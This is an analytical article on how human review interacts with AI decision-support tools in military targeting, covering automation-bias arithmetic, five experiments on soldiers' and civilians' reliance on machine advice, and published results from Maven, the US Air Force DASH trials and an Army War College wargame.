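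A more accurate tool doesn't solve this problem, and might make it worse by removing a reason for caution. But the argument assumes that the army has enough weapons and that its other reasons for restraint are weak. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would strike just as widely without the tools, as far as its people could manage.

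### How many wrong targets a reviewer lets through

A simple model shows how much human review can matter. A tool makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. The reviewer therefore approves 30 wrong nominations and 810 right ones, so 3.6% of approvals are wrong, compared with 10% without review.

Now let the reviewer accept half the nominations unread. Those 500 contain 50 wrong targets and 450 right ones, and all of them pass. The reviewed half adds 15 wrong and 405 right. In total 65 wrong and 855 right targets get through, and 7.1% of approvals are wrong. In general, with *N* nominations, a share *p* of them wrong, a share *s* reviewed, a catch rate *h* and a mistaken rejection rate *f*,

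wrong approvals = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *h*)

right approvals = *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* × *f*)

Skipping reviews lets through 45 more right targets as well as 35 more wrong ones. Full review is better for anyone who thinks a wrong strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed target (45 divided by 35), which must be nearly everyone.

This can happen even with diligent reviewers. If the tool doubles its output to 2,000 nominations and the staff can still review only 1,000, accepting the rest produces the same 7.1%, and wrong approvals rise from 30 to 130. Reduced review can also cancel the advantage of a better tool. If only 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong but reviewers now read only half of the 1,000, about 33 wrong targets are approved, slightly more than the 30 approved when reviewers read all of the worse tool's nominations.

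A reviewer who reads everything can still become too trusting. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models a human and an automated module that both try to separate legitimate targets from noise. It uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. In the simplest version, the ability to tell them apart is

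*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer above, *d′* is about 1.8. If the same reviewer relaxes and rejects only 2% of right targets, the formula implies that they will catch only 40% of wrong ones. They then approve 60 wrong and 882 right, and 6.4% of approvals are wrong, although their eye for a bad target is as good as ever.

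Some relaxation of scrutiny is sensible when a good tool has flagged a target. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best policy is to accept a target more readily when the system has flagged it and less readily when it hasn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) adds that taking more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the human, and can make them worse when the human is more accurate. So an officer needs to know the tool's accuracy on this kind of target in this place, which may differ from its average accuracy.

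### Why a second check may add little

The obvious precaution is a second reviewer. If the second is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 9 of the 100 wrong targets and 729 right ones pass both reviews, so 1.2% of approved targets are wrong.

But the two reviewers' mistakes are often related. Suppose a building became a school years ago but the database still lists it as a barracks. Both reviewers read the same entry and approve the target. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a search for cues to a problem, which depends on whether those cues are accessible, observable and timely. In this case the file contains no cue, so reading it more carefully won't reveal the error.

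How much the second check helps depends on how many of the 30 wrong targets the first reviewer missed come from the shared database. If 20 do, the second reviewer can catch most of the other 10, and about 21 wrong targets pass. If all 30 do, the second reviewer catches none. The second check may even raise the share of approvals that are wrong, because it rejects another 81 right targets.

| Review of 1,000 nominations | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
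|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One reviewer reads all | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| One reviewer reads half | 65 | 855 | 7.1% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated mistakes | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Two reviewers, 20 errors in the shared database | 21 | 729 | 2.8% |
| Two reviewers, 30 errors in the shared database | 30 | 729 | 4.0% |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can pass through a tool into a decision to use force, even with a human formally in control. Talbert proposes having one person locate a target and another authorise the attack. That helps against haste and overconfidence, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the data if both people rely on the same outdated entry.

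*Beyond AI advice* examines a different arrangement, in which the human and the AI judge separately and a second human decides if they disagree. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the final answer is right about 90% of the time. But if the human and the AI rely on the same database, they may agree on a wrong answer, and then nobody consults the second human.

A second check is worth much more if it uses different evidence from the first, such as a photograph taken this morning or a list of schools from an aid organisation. Lewis and Ilachinski's change detector would provide some of that evidence. An AI tool can repeat an old error or help expose it, depending on the data it receives.

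### Where the two sides expect different results

Each side's mechanisms imply things that observers could, at least in principle, see.

| What to observe | If the tool helps judgement | If it damages judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes and missed targets | Both fall | Officers approve more targets of every kind, so wrong strikes rise |
| Time spent on each nomination | Falls for easy cases and rises for hard ones | Falls for all cases |
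| Wrong nominations that testers plant | Officers catch at least as many as they would without the tool, even when busy | Officers catch fewer, especially when busy |
| Mistakes due to recent changes at the site | Become rarer | Stay as common, with many traceable to old database entries |
| Number of strikes | Follows the commander's aims | Follows the number of nominations |

Observers could also tell some of the harmful mechanisms apart. If the triage trap is the problem, officers should decide better once they can see the candidates that the software discarded. If automation bias is the problem, they will keep choosing the option the software recommends even with the alternatives in front of them. If numbers are displacing context, officers who see a low casualty estimate are likely to approve a strike even when the file contains a credible report of a wedding next door, while those who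 see the same file without the estimate are likely to hesitate.

If Shereshevsky's argument about restraint is right, an army that lost its decision-support tool in the middle of a campaign should carry out fewer strikes, and the number should stay down even with plenty of bombs and aircraft. If the staff instead hired more analysts and were soon striking as many places as before, the ease of nominating targets with the tool probably did not drive the destruction.

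## Experiments on how soldiers and civilians use machine advice

In an experiment, unlike in a log of real strikes, researchers can decide beforehand what each target is, choose at random who gets advice, and plant wrong advice to see who catches it. Researchers have done at least some of this in five studies of military identification or strike decisions. In one, people deferred to a machine most of the time even though its advice was worthless. In others, people trusted a machine less than a human adviser, or ignored it. The studies disagree partly because people behaved differently in them, and partly because researchers use "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" for different measurements.

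### Friendly and enemy aircraft

The largest of the five is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They showed 9,000 adults pictures of aircraft and asked whether each plane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. The samples represented the adult populations of the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and urban adults in China and Russia.

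*What is Human in Judgment?* reuses the task and describes how it works. Three features distinguish the planes: wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. Participants practised on five planes with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more planes, with some features partly hidden. The last five planes were harder, and in the hardest cases one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be certain.

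After each first answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and could not change the answer.

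Across the full sample, people changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as well tested. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The authors compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The result for people with the most background needs some caution, because "background" mostly meant having used AI products or heard about them, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered the survey's questions about how AI works.

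### What the West Point figures measure

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought cadets might rely on AI more than civilians because military life rewards speed, or less because of their training. The results suggested that cadets relied on it less, but the main figures are hard to interpret.

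| Easier planes, advice from AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the count | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two rates for the same mistake, and the second is about twice the first, probably because the count of 516 trials includes some that should have been excluded. According to the paper, the count covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets judging five easier planes each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials with advice before any were excluded. Advice that is right at random half the time will contradict half of anyone's first answers, however skilled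 they are, so only about 260 trials should have remained.

If the 516 are all the easier trials with AI advice, the advice was wrong in about 258 of them. Twenty mistakes in 258 trials is 7.8% for soldiers, and the same calculation gives 18.0% for civilians. Both are close to the model's estimates, which are based only on trials with wrong advice. This reading of the 516 is an inference from the published numbers, but the match in both groups makes 8% and 18% better figures to quote than 4% and 9%.

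The same inference undermines the figure for algorithm aversion. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, then 229 refusals would mean that they turned down good advice nearly nine times in ten. It's much more likely that the 229 include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's right answer and the cadet kept it. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, then the AI agreed with a right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials and contradicted a wrong one in the other 59. Cadets would have refused the good advice in about 30 of those 59, or half. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, because the number of trials with right advice is also a guess. The trials need to be recounted before anyone relies on the paper's claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

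The 8% switching figure understates how much wrong advice got past the cadets, because it leaves out trials in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. Based on the practice scores, that would have happened in about 23% of the trials with wrong advice. Adding the 8% gives wrong final answers in roughly 31% of those trials, and most of these were mistakes the cadets had made themselves before the AI confirmed them. The cadets therefore caught about 69% of the AI's errors. That is close to the 70% catch rate in the earlier example of a reviewer checking nominations, though identifying a drawing of an aircraft is very different from checking a target file.

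### Why the cadets did better

The paper concludes that cadets have better calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the adviser's accuracy. But participants got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they couldn't learn that the advice was right only half the time. Civilians had scored 52% in practice, where guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is guessing and hears that an algorithm has been extensively tested has a good reason to accept its answer, so accepting it isn't automation bias in the strict sense.

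But skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. After the study's model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians'. None of those factors made a significant difference. The model assumed that AI background had a linear effect, so it would not have detected a curve like the one in the nine-country study.

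The experiment did not train anyone, although Defense One reported that it showed cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. The cadets were Americans who answered in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. The cadets were also mostly men, more of them studied science or engineering, and the 45% who took part did so for a small amount of course credit. Training may well have helped, as the authors suggest, but they say they can't prove it. A comparison with young American civilians who took the test in the same month as the cadets would rule out nationality and test date as explanations.

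The cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike, changing 6.5% of their answers for an AI and 6.1% for a human. Claims about testing had more influence. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. (The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but cadets switch much less than civilians in both.) These claims were assigned at random and gave no information about the advice, so the cadets were somewhat easier to mislead when a claim of extensive testing accompanied wrong advice. The paper takes their greater trust in a tested adviser as a sign of good judgement, and such trust is generally sensible.

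People's stated views of AI seem to be a poor guide to how they use it. Cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while civilians tended to agree. Yet the two groups had nearly identical overall trust scores, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person's score didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. This limits what we can learn from attitude surveys. In one such survey, an author at Brookings asked American officers to rate their trust in nine randomised scenarios for AI-enhanced weapons and found them generally sceptical.

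### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, civilians played armed-drone operators. They saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot, in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. The participant could then reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile.

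The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants still reversed most of the identifications it disputed, along with their decisions to kill, and became much less accurate than they had been alone. They also felt more confident when the robot agreed. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and making it look and act more human increased trust only modestly.

If someone who is right 70% of the time gives way in 60% of disagreements with an adviser who is tossing a coin, their accuracy falls to 58%. The adviser agrees with them half the time, and those answers stay 70% right. In the other half, the person keeps 40% of their right answers and corrects 60% of their wrong ones, which leaves them 46% right.

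Participants in this experiment could not recheck the evidence because the symbol had vanished. With the easier aircraft, the picture and the guide to its features were enough to show which answer was right. A military analyst can be in either position. They can zoom in on a howitzer, but may be unable to see why software has linked a phone number to a militant group.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica of a real system

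The two experiments closest to an actual strike decision are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

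Shereshevsky describes what is almost certainly the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The team had set out to learn which source would make approval more likely. The University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggested that soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and doubts about who answers for its mistakes.

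This is strong evidence against the popular claim that soldiers defer to a recommendation because a machine made it. The sample is large, the participants belong to a military that has used such tools in war, and the interface imitates a real one. But the evidence doesn't show that soldiers trust the machine too little, or that they would catch its errors.

A study that only compares how soldiers respond to human and AI advice can't show whether they trust both too much. Suppose soldiers approve 70% of the strikes that a human analyst recommends and 60% of those that an AI recommends, but only 40% of the strikes from each source should go ahead. The study would report aversion to the algorithm, even though at least a third of the AI-recommended strikes that soldiers approved were wrong. To detect automation bias, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and compare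 the results with the decisions of soldiers who receive no recommendation.

The extra caution about collateral damage is also hard to interpret. If soldiers hesitate over an AI recommendation because many civilians might die, they may be rejecting sound advice or giving a dangerous strike the scrutiny it deserves. A legal adviser and a commander might judge the same hesitation differently.

According to a reader who summarised the paper's results on Schneier on Security, approval was higher among soldiers who were male, politically conservative or more vengeful towards the adversary. If so, two officers could see the same screen and decide differently for reasons that no change to the software would affect.

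### Whether explanations help

Shereshevsky reports that the gap between human and AI advice disappeared when the Israeli researchers gave soldiers more detailed information. According to Shereshevsky's summary, the second experiment attached three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. The abstract calls this "explainable AI" and says it led to more thoughtful evaluations.

That summary suggests that both human and AI advice came with more detailed information in the second experiment. If so, the effect of explanations has to be estimated by comparing the two experiments, and any other difference between them could have contributed to the result. Still, it makes sense that soldiers care less about who produced a conclusion once they can see what it was based on.

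An explanation can make people accept advice without making them better at judging it. Suppose officers approve half of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones. If explanations raise approval of the right ones to 80% and leave approval of the wrong ones at 50%, the officers' judgement has improved. If approval of both rises to 80%, the officers have become more compliant and will approve more wrong strikes. A gap between how people treat human and AI advice could disappear in either case. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which explanations that were too simple or took too much effort to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI.

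Talbert's triage trap can also affect explanations, because an officer can't weigh a fourth intercepted message if the software displays only three.

### Labels that nobody used

The fifth study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon with a mouse and protected a patrol 500 metres away. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were told in the briefing that some civilians in the area carried weapons.

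Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct on-screen labels like those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels significantly affected whether trainees made the correct decision to shoot or hold fire.

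Trainees in the cabin series had plenty of room to improve. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, which converts a score into a probability, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but shot him about 71% of the time when he had a camera, and more often when the footage was poor. A correct label should prevent such mistakes. In the other series, trainees were right about 95% of the time on the clearer footage, so labels could hardly have helped there.

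The study is too small to rule out an effect that would matter to an army. For the clearer cabin clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, with a standard error of 0.21. Average accuracy in those clips was about 70%, and within the usual margin of error, correct labels could have raised it to about 78% or lowered it to about 61%.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels altogether because they had been told the labels could be inaccurate, or that people may prefer their own eyes to an unfamiliar tool. A third possibility is that labels are weak advice because they describe an object and leave the viewer to decide what it means, whereas the robot in the drone experiment told participants that they were wrong. A trainee who has already decided that the approaching stranger is dangerous might not read the label next to the stranger's hand.

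### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Form of advice | Could they check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Second opinion on an aircraft | Yes, except in the hardest rounds | More switching when the adviser was "tested"; most over-reliance among people with a little AI background |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The same | Yes, in the rounds used to measure errors | About 8% of cadets' and 18% of civilians' wrong-advice trials led to a switch |
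| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | A robot's opinion on who is an enemy | No | Participants reversed most disputed answers |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Recommended strike | Partly, once they had source data | Less approval for AI than for human advice, until more detail closed the gap |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Labels on video | Yes, by watching | No detectable effect |

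The results in the table suggest that people defer to machine advice when they can't check it and trust their own judgment when they can. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied only the ability to check. The drone study also differed from the others in its participants, its use of a talking robot and its reliance on memory.

How aversion affects civilians depends on whether the advice favors a strike or warns against one. The Israeli soldiers were deciding whether to approve strikes, so distrusting the AI meant fewer strikes. When the advice is a warning, the same distrust can lead to civilian deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the USS Vincennes as an example, saying its crew overrode a correct civilian identification in 1988 and shot down an airliner. The aircraft experiments included both "friendly" and "enemy" advice, so their data could show whether people follow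 one more readily than the other, but the West Point paper combines the two kinds of advice.

Stakes are harder to reproduce. The Israeli result fits a wider finding that people become more wary of algorithms as a decision grows more serious. But participants in an experiment know that nobody will die, which may make them more casual than they would be in war. They also know that researchers are watching how carefully they decide, which may have the opposite effect. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

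The experiments also do not isolate time pressure. In the aircraft task, the harder rounds combined tight time limits with hidden features and always came last, so any extra reliance on advice could come from haste, uncertainty or boredom. All the tasks were short, and the cadets finished theirs in a median of 12 minutes. Unnamed sources have described officers in Gaza approving names in as little as 20 seconds, though Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts. No participant in the experiments faced a queue of hundreds of nominations at the end of a long shift.

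Two features of the aircraft and drone tasks probably make people look more independent than they would be with a fielded tool. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer using a targeting tool often sees the nomination first. The experimental advisers were also wrong half the time, while a fielded tool may be consistently right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A staff that has seen 200 good nominations in a row may therefore be much worse at catching the next bad one than a cadet in a 12-minute test.

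The aircraft experiments also could not show whether people miss what a machine fails to flag, since participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. Participants in all five studies decided alone, whereas standing procedures in a headquarters may require a junior analyst to accept anything above a certain confidence score, and then the analyst's own scepticism hardly matters.

### Whether people and AI do better together

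The broadest evidence comes from outside the military. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small loss roughly equal to dropping from the 50th percentile to the 41st.

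The combination did beat humans working alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. Both results can be true at once. If analysts identify 80% of vehicles correctly, the software 90%, and analysts using the software 86%, the software improves the analysts' accuracy by six points but leaves it four points below its own. A supporter of AI tools could cite the gain, and a critic of human review the shortfall.

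For most strike decisions, the relevant comparison is with unaided humans, and it favours the tools. Adding a person can lower accuracy, which matters for narrower jobs such as finding vehicles in satellite images. But accuracy scores don't measure the judgement of proportionality, which is much of the reason for involving a person.

Combinations of people and AI tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising the machine's mistakes. If that holds for targeting, an experienced imagery analyst would gain from a mediocre tool, while an inexperienced one might overrule a good tool when it is right. Combining people and AI also reduced performance mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a strike decision does.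 Combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text. People and AI may therefore work together better when drafting a target file than when approving one.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the human-AI combinations performed. Together with the Israeli result, this suggests that explanations may have a more reliable effect on whether people accept advice than on whether they are right.

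The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them was generally weaker than today's. A better tool would probably increase the gain over unaided humans, but it would also increase the number of tasks on which people using the AI do worse than the AI alone. Few of the tasks resembled targeting, and a typical participant's mistakes could harm no one. The pooled figure of 0.64 therefore can't be used to predict results in a targeting cell, where the tool's accuracy on local targets may be unknown and the people it observes may be trying to deceive it.

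## Military exercises and staff trials

Armed forces have also tested AI tools with trained officers working as a staff, sometimes for days and with the software they would use in war. The results they publish are mostly about speed. They give figures on mistakes less often, and the best-known claim doesn't include any.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, helped develop Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The 2003 cell handled urgent targets and is reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

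Probasco doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes from detection to firing, or something else. She gives no error rate for either cell. She was studying how the Army and its contractors built the software, and she considered details of its use inappropriate to publish. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, watched one exercise in June 2023, and had a formal agreement with the corps, which shared data from Maven. The claim may therefore be based on a proper measurement, but outsiders can't check it, and most of the people who supplied the information had a stake in the result.

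Among later accounts, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The claim has also become stronger, and in the 2026 version 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000. That goes beyond matching the larger cell's performance, because a small cell could pass targets along just as quickly without doing everything the larger one did, such as keeping the no-strike list up to date.

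It is also unclear who counts as one of the 20. Engineers from the software companies sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. At least 21 companies contributed to Maven. If the 20 leave out these engineers while the 2,000 include everyone who kept the 2003 cell running, the saving in staff is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

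A large reduction in staff is plausible. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His figures are rough, but if they applied to the 2003 cell and software had removed all the data gathering, the analysis would still have needed 60 people. To get down to 20, the staff would also have had to cut analysis time by two-thirds. A better display may have helped them work faster, or they may have checked less.

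The exercises were also easier than the war. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in summer 2020 when the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers agreed it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the corps's first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Cogbill, a deputy commander of the corps, later told C4ISRNET that soldiers could pass a target through the system in under a minute.

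Soldiers in the corps switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling, and when one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, they had the developers improve it. This counts against the idea that soldiers believe whatever appears on the screen, though they could only react to errors they noticed. The programme also hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, so accuracy records probably exist, and the Pentagon could publish a summary next to the claim about staffing.

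### How often Maven is right

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article that summarises this reporting, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Military Times, which attributes the data to the Pentagon, Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

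Terrain affects the performance of AI models as much as weather does. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Each algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, so an army that moves to a new region may have to collect a new set before the software works well.

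A model's confidence score may stay high when its accuracy drops. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

It's hard to say what 60% means for strikes, because the published figure doesn't separate missed targets from false detections. In a valley with 100 tanks, one program might mark 60 of them and nothing else, so staff miss 40 targets. Another might mark all 100 tanks and also 67 tractors, so staff may bomb farmers. Either program could be described as right about 60% of the time. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections by the early version used in Somalia were wrong.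 It also describes a raid in which the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Maven may still be useful despite scoring below the analysts' 84%, because the armed forces have far more images than their analysts can review. CSIS cites an estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. If a day's images contained 1,000 military vehicles, and the analysts had time to review images containing 100 of them, they would find 84 without software. Software that finds 60% would mark 600, including hundreds in images that nobody would have opened. If it also wrongly marked 600 other objects, such as tractors, the analysts would have 1,200 marks to check, and the benefit would depend on whether they had time to do so.

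The two percentages also don't measure how well analysts do with Maven's help. If both figures give the share of vehicles found, and analysts and software miss vehicles independently of each other, together they would find about 94%. The true figure would probably be lower, because snow and camouflage hide vehicles from both. A test of analysts with and without Maven's marks would settle this, but the reported tests compared the software with people.

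All these figures are old for a technology that has changed so quickly. CSIS says that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy rate. The newer figures measure output. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 a day with them, and that staff were losing the ability to cross-check. Today's models are probably more than 60% accurate in good conditions. It matters more whether they still lose half their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, which a higher average wouldn't show.

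### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has released more detailed results from its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials, in which serving personnel and software companies work on planning problems together in Las Vegas. In the second trial, in August 2025, they worked on how to strike a given set of targets. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the software made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) said that two companies' tools each gave more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

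In the press release, Colonel Jonathan Zall said this trial had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Within days, Major General Robert Claude told a conference that the software had made plans about 400 times faster than people, but that not all of the plans were viable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the contrast between Claude's caution and the release.

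Both accounts can be true, because software that matches human accuracy will still produce many bad plans if the humans do too. The release mentioned a tool whose recommendations were valid only 70% of the time. It added that one adjustment "would have" raised this above 90%, but that figure is a prediction about a rerun.

The number of options also creates work. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those would be unworkable, and an officer who spent one minute on each of the 300 would need five hours to read them. In practice the software would have to pick a few to show, and the officer would be back in Talbert's triage trap, choosing among options that a program had already filtered.

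The third trial, in September 2025, gave the same kinds of problem to tools from six companies and to military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), these included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of the plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% for the best tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said in the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software could generate plans in under a minute. He also called it "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes, so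 the two figures may come from different comparisons.

The gap between 48% and 97% compares the typical human plan with the best of six tools. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. If all six tools had a true rate of 85% and each made 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 93%. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but an air force would have to test the winning tool again on new problems to learn how good it is.

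Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their training. Most knew air operations, and one was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat each target, then had an hour to solve the problems under pressure. Unlike the best software, people forgot or misremembered what they had read. Participants also lacked the classified networks and data they normally use, because approving new software for those networks could have taken months.

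The winning company's developers had reworked every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The time of under a minute presumably doesn't include this work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat some of it whenever the data changed.

The result still has some value despite these conditions, because war also confronts staffs with unfamiliar problems and more material than they can read, and software that retains everything would be valuable then. But the trial doesn't show how the tools compare with experienced planners on familiar work. Ohlund said that none of the six was ready for operational use, and that drafting such plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute.

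Another problem is that the Air Force, which runs the programme the tools are meant to join, also decided which plans were valid. Breaking Defense doesn't report whether the people marking the plans knew which ones came from software. If they knew, their hopes for the programme could have influenced the scores in either direction, though probably not by 49 points.

Despite the name of the trials, the headline figures compare people with machines, so they don't show whether officers plan better with the software than without it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said in the official article that she had been sceptical but found the tools a "solid starting point to build from". Her account fits the civilian experiments described earlier, in which people and AI combined better when drafting than when choosing between options. But it is only one favourable opinion, selected for publication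 by the Air Force.

### A machine on the staff

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes two wargames at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers could consult a chatbot. The chatbot, Scale AI's Donovan, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

The first game was set in the Pacific and involved students on a course for theatre army staffs. Earlier games had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players didn't notice this until about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose.

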